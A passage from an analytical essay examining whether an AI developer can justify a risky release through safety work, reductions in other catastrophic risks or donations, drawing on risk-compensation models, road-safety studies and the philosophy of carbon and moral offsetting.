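The result also reverses if *k* is negative, which means the laboratory considers life without AI worse than catastrophe. More safety effort then raises the chance of survival, as the last column shows. But such a laboratory takes so much risk that the chance of survival never exceeds 37 per cent.

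Other formulas for the risk can make the effect milder or more abrupt. If survival is 1 − *C*²/*S*, small amounts of capability are almost harmless. Survival is then 67 per cent for any *S* when *k* = 0, and when *k* = 1 it falls from 89 per cent at *S* = 1 to 81 per cent at *S* = 4. Trammell says that his results also hold if survival is *S*/(*C* + *S*), but then the laboratory has no best choice once *S* exceeds *k*, because it always gains by raising *C*. It therefore raises *C* to whatever limit there is. With *k* = 1 and a limit of 3, survival drops from 100 to 25 per cent as *S* passes 1, and climbs back to 57 per cent by *S* = 4, so safety work lowers survival only at that one point. Nobody knows which formula is closest to the truth for AI.

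Trammell's laboratory makes no mistakes, whereas many descriptions of risk compensation blame overconfidence. If the laboratory always believed that *S* was twice its true value, survival would be lower throughout (14 per cent instead of 37 when *k* = 0), but extra safety effort would still push survival in the same direction. Misjudging what the extra effort achieves makes more difference. Suppose that *k* = 0 and *S* rises from 1 to 4. If the laboratory thinks that its protection has only doubled, it chooses *C* = 2 and survival rises to 61 per cent. If it thinks that its protection has grown sixteenfold, it chooses *C* = 16 and survival falls to 2 per cent.

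If the laboratory commits to a level of capability before others do their safety work, the full benefit of that work goes toward a better chance of survival. In practice, developers respond after a delay, and the world is safer in the meantime. The model also leaves out two things that could make matters worse. A laboratory may cut its own safety work when others do more, and competition between several developers may strengthen their response.

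### The evidence from cars and racing

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without these devices, but Peltzman found that the devices had not lowered road deaths. They saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks.

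Peltzman relied on trends in published fatality figures and their relation to economic and other variables, as Robertson (1977) explains in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. With this method, a researcher has to estimate how many people would have died without the regulations, and an error in that estimate can be mistaken for a change in how people drive.

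Most later studies of ordinary drivers found a much smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used trends over time and found some compensation, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or none. The most direct evidence on pedestrians comes from *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), which covers 236,000 vehicles that crashed between 1975 and 1978 and controls for their type and age. The federal standards were associated with about 37,000 fewer deaths. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists also fell somewhat, whereas Peltzman's theory implies they should have risen.

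Some economists have studied motor racing because weather, drink and the mix of vehicles, which all affect accidents on public roads, vary less there. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. They could compare the same drivers on the same tracks as the cars became safer, Sobel told Insurance Journal in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), their data ran from 1972 to 1993, and a 10 per cent improvement in car safety led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving. The pattern also appeared in a separate analysis of five drivers with long careers, so a changing field of drivers is less likely to explain it.

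Total injuries still fell. If a 10 per cent safer car cuts the chance of injury in each accident by 10 per cent, and 2 per cent more recklessness causes 2 per cent more accidents, injuries fall by 8.2 per cent instead of 10. The extra recklessness offset about a fifth of the improvement. Accidents would have had to rise by about 11 per cent to offset all of it.

The extra accidents can also hurt people whom the safety measure doesn't protect. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment and found more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. Their data cover the introduction of a head and neck restraint for drivers, according to *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). The largest response in racing comes from Formula One, where safety changes between 1963 and 1973 are estimated to have left the number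 of driver casualties unchanged on average (*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*).

None of these studies found that safer cars made drivers as a group more likely to be hurt or killed. Trammell's model without a limit implies that safer cars should have raised this risk for racing drivers, whose *k* is positive because they presumably prefer retirement to death. The findings therefore count against this extreme version of the model. Trammell expects compensation usually to be only partial. He explains the stronger response in racing by noting that driving slightly faster can win a race, while an ordinary driver gains little from it.

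But the studies cover only cars that people were already driving and races that were already taking place, so they can't detect accidents that happen because a machine has become safe enough to use at all. In Trammell's model with *k* = 1, survival falls most steeply when the laboratory first moves above *C* = 0. The studies may also miss slow changes, because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and to change their habits. Building Speed recounts that motor insurance claims fell by 40 per cent when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967. Claims were back to normal after six weeks, but road deaths took two years to return to their old level.

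### How little is known about AI

There is no comparable evidence for AI. Trammell had found no attempt to measure risk compensation for existential risks. His one example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models more reliable, and he suggests that it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Testing this would require knowing what the companies would have released without the technique, which is difficult because there is only one history of AI to study, rather than hundreds of races to compare as in NASCAR.

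A reader's comment on Trammell's post questions whether the model applies to AI. Risk compensation occurs only if safety concerns are keeping developers well below the capability they would otherwise choose. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up, so it just lowers the risk. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint in 2024, but he expected more once they could build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk, which would make risk compensation stronger. Where a company does delay or withhold a system because of its dangers, any technique that eases those concerns may lead to an earlier release.

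According to the comment, much safety work informs people about risk, for example by testing what a model can do. If developers disagree about the danger, the least worried one will go ahead first, and shared evidence could prevent that. Trammell's *S* doesn't include such work, because a test that reveals an unexpected danger makes the developer more cautious without making the system safer.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

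Trammell's laboratory chooses to take more risk, but the climber's chalk argument in *AI Safety* doesn't depend on such a choice. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne count any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people as a failure, and they assume that a failure will certainly happen. They also assume that a safety measure postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful, and that the failure is then worse. These two assumptions are about what to expect on average, so exceptions don't refute them. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous later.

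An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. AI could help with safety too, but if its power to protect and its power to harm are evenly matched, chance will at some point put harm ahead. These are good reasons to expect that some risk will always remain, but failure can still be unlikely. If the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is about 2 per cent. If human fallibility keeps the hazard rate from falling below 0.1 per cent a year, failure is certain in the long run, but it could take almost 700 years to become more likely than not.

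Others would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage. According to *AI Safety*, this approach faces the same obstacles, and undoing damage is harder than preventing it. The paper concedes that ordinary measures of this kind are valuable, and that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea. Although they let the climber get higher, she can grab them when she slips.

A third reply is that later failures count as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people before blowing up a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. The village can be saved, but the town and the city are certain to be destroyed. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes his first attack much larger. Cappelen and his co-authors respond that catastrophe from AI is not certain in this way, and that a small disaster might lead people to take precautions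 against a larger one. They accept that the overall effect is then complicated.

The value of a safety measure depends largely on whether an early failure would stop people from going further. Suppose that without the measure an AI system kills 10,000 people, and everyone then gives up such systems for good. With the measure, there is either no failure or a later one that kills all eight billion people. Judged only by the number of deaths, the measure is worth having only if the chance of the later failure is below 1 in 800,000. If people would instead carry on after the early failure and face the same chance of the later one, the measure saves 10,000 lives without putting any others at greater risk. The climber's short fall ends her climb, but nobody knows whether a disaster with 10,000 deaths would end the development of dangerous AI.

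The argument also loses its force once a system can kill everyone, since a later failure can't kill more people. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that killing everyone is the worst an AI system could do, because it might instead enslave and torture people.

### Who applies the results

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, argues more generally that whether any technical advance in AI safety is good depends on how people apply it. A model that reliably obeys its user will also obey one who wants help building a dangerous AI system, and a truthful model will answer that user's questions correctly. Methods for understanding what happens inside a model help developers improve it faster. Companies quickly build products and internal tools from advances in getting AI to do what they want, so Critch thinks safety research almost always speeds up AI development too.

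Unlike Trammell's argument, this one doesn't depend on developers responding to lower risk, because someone who never thinks about risk can still put an obedient model to bad use. Critch concludes that researchers have to predict who will use their results and for what. He does not conclude that they should stop, or even that faster development is always worse, since it might be safer to reach powerful AI before the world has built up a huge stock of computing power that such a system could suddenly exploit.

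A technique that can do harm in some hands may not do harm on balance. Someone who thinks that disobedient AI is a much greater danger than AI that obeys the wrong people can accept everything Critch says and still work on obedience. But she is then relying on a judgement about the world outside the laboratory, which could be wrong even if her technical work is good.

### How far premise (2) holds

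Premise (2) is true if it means that a given amount of safety work doesn't reliably improve the chance of survival by a fixed amount. Safety work can even reduce that chance without anyone being careless or mistaken. The evidence from cars refutes the stronger claim that people always cancel the benefit. For AI, the premise is most plausible when fear of catastrophe is the main thing holding developers back, the benefits of going further are very large, and the new technique helps most with the systems they have been afraid to release.

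The developer in the example offered more safety effort on a particular release. If that system and its uses stay the same, the effort can lower the risk of the release as promised, but the developer can still build something more dangerous next. A limit on the risk of each release would not prevent this, because the developer with the 3 per cent limit never broke it, but a limit on capability could. Trammell suggests policies that raise *S* and cap *C* together. In his model with *k* = 1 and a cap of 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 raises survival from 61 to 78 per cent.

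## Cancelling one catastrophic risk with a reduction in another

The example developer offered to make up for its release by paying for vaccine plants that make a fatal pandemic one percentage point less likely. According to premise (3), this cannot work, but the premise is false in the simplest model of several dangers.

Suppose that over the next century AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and pandemics have a 3 per cent chance. Suppose also that the two dangers are independent, so that the presence of one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Humanity survives only if it survives both, and the probability of that is

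*S* = (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.03) = 87.3 per cent.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If *a* is the risk from AI and *p* the risk from pandemics,

ln *S* = ln(1 − *a*) + ln(1 − *p*).

Survival depends only on the total, so a gain in one term can make up for a loss in the other. If the release raises AI risk to 11 per cent, the AI term falls by 0.0112. Pandemic risk has to fall to about 1.9 per cent for the pandemic term to rise by as much. Offsetting one point of AI risk therefore takes a cut of about 1.09 points in pandemic risk. The cut has to be slightly more than one point because protection against pandemics is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone. The developer's plants, which remove exactly one point, would leave the chance of survival at 87.2 per cent.

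An offset also needs a large enough risk to reduce. If pandemic risk was only 1 per cent before the release, the chance of survival was 89.1 per cent. Even eliminating pandemics after the release would bring it back only to 89.0 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to risks at different times. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1 per cent this century and falls by a tenth in each later one, humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord wants people to set a strict "risk budget" for the whole future and divide it between generations. On this view, a lasting reduction in risk can offset a single increase. If the plants permanently lowered the yearly risk of a fatal pandemic by 0.01 percentage points, they would make up for the release in about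 112 years.

### What the sum leaves out

Real dangers are rarely independent. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent and the risk of a fatal pandemic is 3 per cent. At one extreme, the conditions for the two never occur together. The chance of survival is then 87 per cent, and each point cut from the pandemic risk offsets exactly one point added to the AI risk. At the other extreme, a pandemic would kill everyone only in circumstances where AI was going to do so anyway. The chance of survival is then 90 per cent with or without pandemics, so building vaccine plants offsets none of the AI risk.

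The truth is probably somewhere in between, because bad government makes both dangers worse. Suppose careless and careful governments are equally likely. Under careless governments, AI risk is 18 per cent and pandemic risk is 6 per cent. Under careful ones, they are 2 per cent and zero. The averages are still 10 and 3 per cent, but average pandemic risk now has to fall by 1.2 points to offset a one-point rise in AI risk. The release could also raise pandemic risk directly, by helping people design pathogens.

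The developer will certainly release its system, but the plants may fail, so they must remove more risk if they do work. If they have a 50 per cent chance of working, they must remove 2.18 points when they work. If the chance is below about 36 per cent, they would have to remove more than the whole 3 per cent, which is impossible. The added AI risk is also an estimate, and the developer gains from underestimating it and from overestimating the plants.

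Some reductions would have happened anyway. If a government would have built the same plants five years later, the developer has paid for only five years of protection. Assuming the pandemic risk is the same every year, those five years reduce it by about 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction the developer needs. The same test applies to the release, so a developer that excuses its release because a competitor would have released a similar system can't also take credit for plants that somebody else would have built.

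The developer could also build the plants without releasing its system, which would make the chance of survival 88.3 per cent. Doing both only restores the chance of survival to its old level, which is almost a percentage point lower. Whether this makes it wrong to impose the added risk is a moral question that the arithmetic can't settle.

Finally, the two risks may fall on different people, even though extinction kills everyone. Suppose the danger from the release comes at once and the protection from pandemics is spread over a century. A 70-year-old with 15 years to live takes on one percentage point of AI risk and gets about 0.16 points of protection. A newborn who lives to 80 gets about 0.87 points, and the remaining protection goes to people who don't exist yet.

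### When the weakest protection sets the level

Some kinds of protection don't add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways in which contributions can combine into a shared good. Economists usually assume summation, where the community gets the total. Under the weakest-link rule it gets only the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule only the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders. If the wall's height varies, the city's safety may depend on the lowest stretch. If there are several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

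The weakest-link rule is

*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ),

where *x*₁ is the first person's contribution and *X* is what everyone gets. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) applies it to computer networks, where an attacker can get in through the least protected machine, and writes the risk as *e*^(−*X*). If one machine has protection of 1 and another has 3, the risk is 37 per cent. Raising the 3 to 10 changes nothing, but lowering the 1 to 0.5 raises the risk to 61 per cent.

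If the risks from AI and pandemics are independent, the weakest-link rule doesn't apply to them, even though either could cause extinction, because lowering either risk raises the chance of surviving both. The rule fits best where an adversary can choose the easiest target. If five companies store copies of the same dangerous AI model, a thief needs only one copy, and a terrorist looking for a pathogen can go to the laboratory with the worst security. One company's extra security can't make up for another's poor security. If each company might instead cause an accident with its own system, the risks are separate, and a lower risk at one company can offset a higher risk at another. Deflecting an asteroid is closer to best-shot, because one capable country can protect everyone.

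Some cases fall between summation and the weakest-link rule. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights give summation, and a weight of zero on all but the smallest gives the weakest-link rule. If the second-smallest contribution has a quarter of the weight of the smallest, it takes four units of it to replace one unit of the smallest. Thieves who sometimes misjudge which company is easiest to rob would produce a pattern like this.

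Varian shows that the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on whoever has the least to gain from it relative to the effort required of them. Adding people therefore tends to make the system less reliable, because a newcomer may find taking care harder than anyone else. He also finds that a required standard can produce the right level of care, but making people pay for the damage they cause is not generally enough. But nobody in a weakest-link system can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules and found, as theory predicts, that people relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule.

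### A dangerous technology that ends other dangers

The developer can build vaccine plants without releasing its system. But some people defend AI on the grounds that it would itself reduce other dangers, and in that case the developer could not get the reduction without releasing the system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. This applies to safe AI, whereas a dangerous system would lower the total risk only if it removed more risk than it added.

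Astral Codex Ten discusses a version of the argument from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which the risk to be reduced is from asteroids. It objects that Ord puts the risk of extinction from asteroids at 0.0001 per cent a century and the risk from building AI too fast at 10 per cent. Eliminating the asteroid risk would therefore offset less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of AI risk. The argument is stronger, it adds, if "asteroids" stands for engineered plagues or nuclear war.

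Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an immediate catastrophe and otherwise permanently removes all other catastrophic risks. If those risks total 3 per cent a century, the chance of surviving the first century is 97 per cent without AI and 90 per cent with it. Without AI, the chance falls to 91.3 per cent over three centuries and 88.5 per cent over four, while with AI it stays at 90 per cent. AI therefore improves the chance of survival only over periods longer than about 350 years. Nobody alive at its release would live long enough to benefit, and the comparison assumes that people find no other way to reduce the risks in that time.

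### State risk and transition risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a model to make this comparison for technology in general, separating state risk from transition risk. State risk, such as the standing danger of nuclear war, lasts as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology. Transition risk comes from taking a new step, such as switching on an AI system whose effects are immediate but unknown.

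Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the chance of never suffering a catastrophe by adding up the hazard rates of all future years. If the sum is *X*, the chance is *e*^(−*X*). If state risk is the only risk, each level of technology adds its hazard rate multiplied by the years spent there. Suppose the world spends fifty years at each of three levels, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent a year, and is then practically safe. *X* is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, *X* is halved and the chance rises to 90 per cent. If technology stops at the first level, the chance is 37 per cent after a thousand years and keeps falling towards zero.

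Speed helps in this way only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite. If *X* is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration.

The reason to expect the hazard rate to fall is that richer people will pay more for safety. Let *A* be the most that people could consume at the current level of technology and *x* the fraction that they do consume, having given up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

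*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *δ̄* sets the overall level of danger and *α* and *β* are positive. New technology makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same. But *β* is larger than *α*, so a society could become safer by holding its consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. While people are poor, the best policy in the model is to give up nothing, and the risk rises. Later they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption, so they give up more of it and the risk falls. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve.

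Long-run survival is possible in this version only if utility has a ceiling, which requires a curvature above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. If Lashkari's lower figures are right, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any constant rate of growth, and faster growth can bring it closer. Whether wealth will make the world safe therefore depends on the curvature of utility, which is uncertain and also affects the price of a large risk.

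In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of survival is 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology lets the world skip ten years of risk, which total about 1.1 per cent. This raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly enough to cancel the risk from the example developer's release if the release is a single shock. But the release would have to advance every technology by ten years, including the protective ones.

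If transition risk were the only risk, stopping progress would be safest. If progress continues, the effect of its speed on total transition risk depends on how the danger of each step changes with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, each step carries the same risk however quickly people take it, so speed doesn't affect the total. Faster progress lowers the total if *ζ* is below 1 and raises it if *ζ* is above 1.

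The table combines both kinds of risk, using invented figures. At the present speed, the world faces a risk of 0.1 per cent a year for a hundred years before it is safe, which adds 0.1 to *X*. The column headings show how much the new steps add to *X* at the present speed.

| Speed of progress | Steps add 0.05, *ζ* = 2 | Steps add 0.4, *ζ* = 2 | Steps add 0.4, *ζ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present speed | 66% | 61% | 45% |
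| Half the present speed | 80% | 67% | 55% |
| Present speed | 86% | 61% | 61% |
| Twice the present speed | 86% | 43% | 64% |
| Four times the present speed | 80% | 20% | 65% |

The safest speed is above zero in every column, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect, because each column includes some state risk, which would make catastrophe certain if people stopped for good. *Strategy* (2026), a post on the business blog 2PM about their paper, concludes that slowing down usually raises the total risk, but that doesn't follow from the safest speed being above zero. In the middle column the safest speed is half the present one, because most of the danger comes from the new steps and grows when people hurry them.

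Safety policy can make speed less dangerous. Once people are giving up consumption for safety, they respond to faster and riskier progress by giving up more. A brief acceleration then lowers transition risk for any *ζ* below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* is the curvature of utility. With the values from the simulation, the limit is 5 instead of 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because in it one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. That is realistic for monitoring wastewater for pathogens, but not for safety equipment, which each laboratory needs to have.

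### Whether faster progress would make the world safer

These results depend on protection keeping pace with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which policy improves with time rather than with technology, dividing the danger by the square of the time elapsed. If the danger from technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the hazard rate falls quickly enough for survival to be possible. If faster progress makes the danger grow in proportion to time to the power of 1.5, catastrophe becomes certain. Treaties and laws may well take years however fast technology moves. A single AI release also speeds up some technologies and not others, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may be better than speeding up everything.

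In the version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, consumption drives the risk. The philosopher Thorstad objected that the worst risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper. The newer model addresses this objection, at least in form, because its hazard rate rises directly with technology. It deals less well with an objection in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier version. According to the comment, countries that fear conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich they are, so wealth alone won't make them choose safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, and they concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

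If the only danger is state risk, which builds up with time spent in the dangerous period, a world that must pass through the peak is safer doing so quickly, however high the peak is. A reader in another thread, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspects that speeding up fails if the peak is high enough. The reader is right if waiting would lower the peak, for example because safety research needs time, or if the danger comes from the transition itself.

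Offsetting risk through faster progress can also put people alive now in more danger for the sake of long-run benefits to later generations. In the example with three levels, doubling the speed of progress raises the risk over the next fifty years from 4.9 to 7.2 per cent, because the worst level arrives sooner.

People who agree that standing still is dangerous can disagree about what to do. *safe stasis fallacy* calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" and leaves open whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or shut down AI development.

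### What remains of premise (3)

A reduction in one catastrophic risk can cancel an increase in another, so premise (3) is false as a general rule. It does hold where everyone's safety depends on the weakest protection, where the reduced danger would have mattered only in worlds that AI was going to destroy anyway, and where the other danger is too small to offset the increase. In other cases, the developer has to show that its reduction is real, that nobody else would have made it, and that it comes soon enough to protect the people who bear the added risk. The same conditions apply to the claim that AI will offset its own danger by ending others, and the benefits may take centuries to outweigh the risk it adds.

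A successful offset also uses up an opportunity that other developers may need. If AI risk is 10 per cent and pandemic risk is 3 per cent, eliminating pandemic risk would offset a rise in AI risk to 12.7 per cent, which is enough for two releases that add one percentage point each. If fifteen developers each plan such a release, thirteen of them will have to find a different risk to reduce.

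## Offsetting a contribution to risk with a donation

The example developer's last proposal was to donate to people who work on safety and let them choose the project. The vaccine plants would reduce a particular risk by an amount somebody could estimate, but whether a donation makes up for anything depends on what the recipients do with it and whom they protect.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson sort offsets by what happens to the victim. Suppose Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her, although he has still harmed her. He might instead give to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF. Neither gift helps Gemma, though either may do more good than paying her bills.

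Whether premise (4) is right that a donation does not undo a contribution to risk depends on which of these acts a donation to AI safety resembles. A donation can't compensate anyone for extinction. It is like catching the brick if it makes the release less dangerous before anything goes wrong, and like the gift to UNICEF if it protects people from something unrelated. Many donations fall somewhere in between, and philosophers have studied such cases mostly in the context of carbon emissions.

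### Whether a carbon offset prevents harm

Someone who takes a flight can pay for trees that absorb as much carbon dioxide as her share of the flight released, so that the atmosphere holds no more of it than if she had stayed at home. In *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), the philosopher Dan Baras rejects what he calls moral equivalence, the claim that emitting and then offsetting is morally no different from not emitting. The claim implies that an average American can pay $210 a year and go on emitting over 14 tonnes a year, more than three times the global average, without guilt. The published version, *Carbon Offsetting* (2024), argues that the net result is never quite the same and that net results are not all that matters. Baras still thinks people should offset what they emit, but he considers it better not to emit.

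John and colleagues explain that the result differs because weather is chaotic, so a small change in one place leads to different weather all over the world within weeks. A passenger's flight over the Atlantic in May and the trees planted to offset it in the Congo Basin in June change the weather in different ways, and the changes don't cancel out. Decades later, some people will die in storms that would otherwise have missed them, and others will escape storms that would have killed them. The passenger has therefore harmed some people and helped others. Marvin, an arsonist, does the same when he burns down a house with a family of six inside and pays for fire safety measures that save at least as many people elsewhere, and nobody thinks his payment makes the fire permissible.

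The philosopher Stefánsson raised a similar objection. Barry and Cullity replied in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* that changing who suffers a harm is different from making anyone's prospects worse. If a lottery will harm one of 100 people, shaking the bag of numbered balls just before the draw has a 99 per cent chance of changing who the victim is. But everyone's risk is still 1 in 100, so shaking the bag imposes no risk. Emitting carbon and removing enough of it at the right times is similar, because nobody can tell in advance who will gain and who will lose. Barry and Cullity use the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, since these determine whether she has been reckless.

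They contrast this with the case of Greg, whose motor boat releases a toxin into one river while he extracts the same amount from another. The people downstream on the first river are now in more danger, and he can't justify that by having made people on the second river safer.

By this test, offsets for extinction risk have an advantage over many others, because extinction threatens everyone at once. If a release adds one percentage point to everybody's risk of death and a donation removes one, nobody's prospects have changed, apart from differences in timing. But the donation must actually reduce the risk of extinction. Berkey reports in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* that Stefánsson thinks people have stronger reasons to give to highly effective charities than to spend the same money on carbon offsets. Barry and Cullity answer that if someone could remove a serious risk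 she imposes, spending the money on helping other people doesn't excuse leaving that risk in place.

Delay matters more when offsetting AI risk than when offsetting carbon. Barry and Cullity cite an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions take about six months of life in total from other people, spread over more than 1,000 years. If the offsets take effect a year late, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or roughly four hours of life. They compare this with the 80 or so hours of life that 50 years of driving takes from American pedestrians under 20. But if the danger from the example developer's release is spread evenly over ten years, and the donation takes effect a year late, a tenth of the added risk remains, or 8 million expected deaths. If the danger comes at the moment of release, any delay makes the donation useless.

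### Offsets that earn no credit

Barry and Cullity call their criterion the Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*. Berkey explains in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* that they compare a set of actions with several baselines, each describing the risk people would face in some other situation. The set must not impose excessive risk relative to any of these baselines. Suppose a boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin, which causes one death downstream on average.

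- The Standard Baseline is the risk if the boater did nothing. If he goes boating and extracts 100 units from the same river, he adds nothing to it.
- The Moralized Baseline includes whatever he already had a duty to do. If the town has paid him to extract 100 units, he can't use that work to offset his trip.
- The Attributional Baseline leaves out risks from other people that he prevented. If he pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then takes one himself, he has added 100 units to a river with neither boat on it.
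- The Combined Baseline covers cases that mix these features.

Barry and Cullity call extracting the toxin sequestering and paying Ned forestalling. They think that only sequestering can usually make the trip permissible.

These conditions would disqualify many donations to AI safety. If the developer already owes the public careful testing of its system, paying for those tests does not count as an offset. A donation to a campaign for regulation may prevent other companies from releasing dangerous systems, but that forestalls risk from others instead of offsetting the developer's own contribution. Research that makes the developer's own system less dangerous is closer to catching the brick. However, nobody can remove AI risk from the world as one can remove a toxin from a river.

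Berkey thinks the rule against forestalling is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin and the boater has $100 for his offset. He can spend it all on extracting 100 units, but Ned will then go boating too, and the river will end up with 1,100 units. Or he can pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend the other $50 on extracting 50 units, which leaves 1,050. The second option is safer for the people downstream, but Barry and Cullity's conditions forbid it while allowing the first.

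Under Berkey's alternative, the boater must spend at least as much as full sequestering would cost, in whatever way lowers the risk most. If sequestering is impossible, he must not go. Berkey argues that other people's wrongdoing should not make it cheaper to impose a risk. Berkey applies this to carbon offsets, which are cheap partly because so few people buy them. If it is wrong to emit for the sake of luxuries without offsetting, a conscientious buyer should pay what an offset would cost if everyone bought one. The example developer would likewise have to pay as if every other developer were competing for the same safety projects. If no project could remove its added risk, it would not be allowed to release the system.

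Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, draws a different distinction, between increasing the risk that someone will die and killing them. A gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk from a half to two thirds, and then steals a bullet, which brings it back to a half. Byrne thinks Annie has not wronged Ben, even if he dies. But if she fires a bullet into the air, stops somebody else from doing the same, and her bullet kills Ben, she has killed him despite preventing the other shot. A subscriber to an AI service is more like Annie when she swaps the revolver, since subscribing only makes it slightly more likely that somebody else's product causes a catastrophe. The developer is closer to Annie when she fires into the air, although it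 could argue that the system's own decisions come between the release and the deaths.

### Making up for a wrong or for the blame

In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster considers Jeff, who eats meat and gives $200 a year more to animal charities than he otherwise would. Foerster assumes that eating meat harms animals and is wrong without an offset, and distinguishes between offsetting its wrongness and offsetting Jeff's blameworthiness. The donation would offset the wrongness if eating meat without donating is wrong but doing both is permissible. It would offset the blameworthiness if eating meat without donating makes Jeff a morally worse person but doing both leaves him no worse than doing neither.

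Foerster adds three conditions so that the idea doesn't cover too much:

- The bad act must remain harmful even when the person also does the good one. Otherwise, a parent who picks up her child after football practice would be offsetting the wrong of leaving the child there.
- The person must be able to do the good act without the bad one. Someone who has to step on a stranger's foot to rescue five people is not offsetting anything.
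- The person must do the good act for the sake of offsetting the bad one.

A company may say that it needs the revenue from a release to pay for safety work. If that is true, it cannot do the good act alone, and John and colleagues would probably call the release a choice of the lesser evil. The company would then have to show that the release does less damage than the alternative. A company that could afford the donation without the release cannot use this defence.

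A defender of offsetting can also require more than a benefit equal to the harm. Foerster suggests that the good act might have to concern the same kind of harm, go beyond what duty requires, or be supported by moral reasons two or three times as strong as those against the bad act. The last condition would suit someone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them.

The leading moral theories disagree about whether an offset can make a wrong act permissible. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, forbids Jeff's plan if the alternative is the best he could do, which is to donate and also give up meat. It permits the plan if the alternative is what he would otherwise do, which is to give up meat and donate less. Kantian ethics, which requires people to treat each person as an end and never merely as a means, mostly rejects such offsets, because helping one person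 doesn't change how someone has treated another. It is more flexible about duties people need to fulfil only some of the time, such as helping others. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022) defended a kind of offsetting by arguing that nobody has to minimise every risk of harm they impose.

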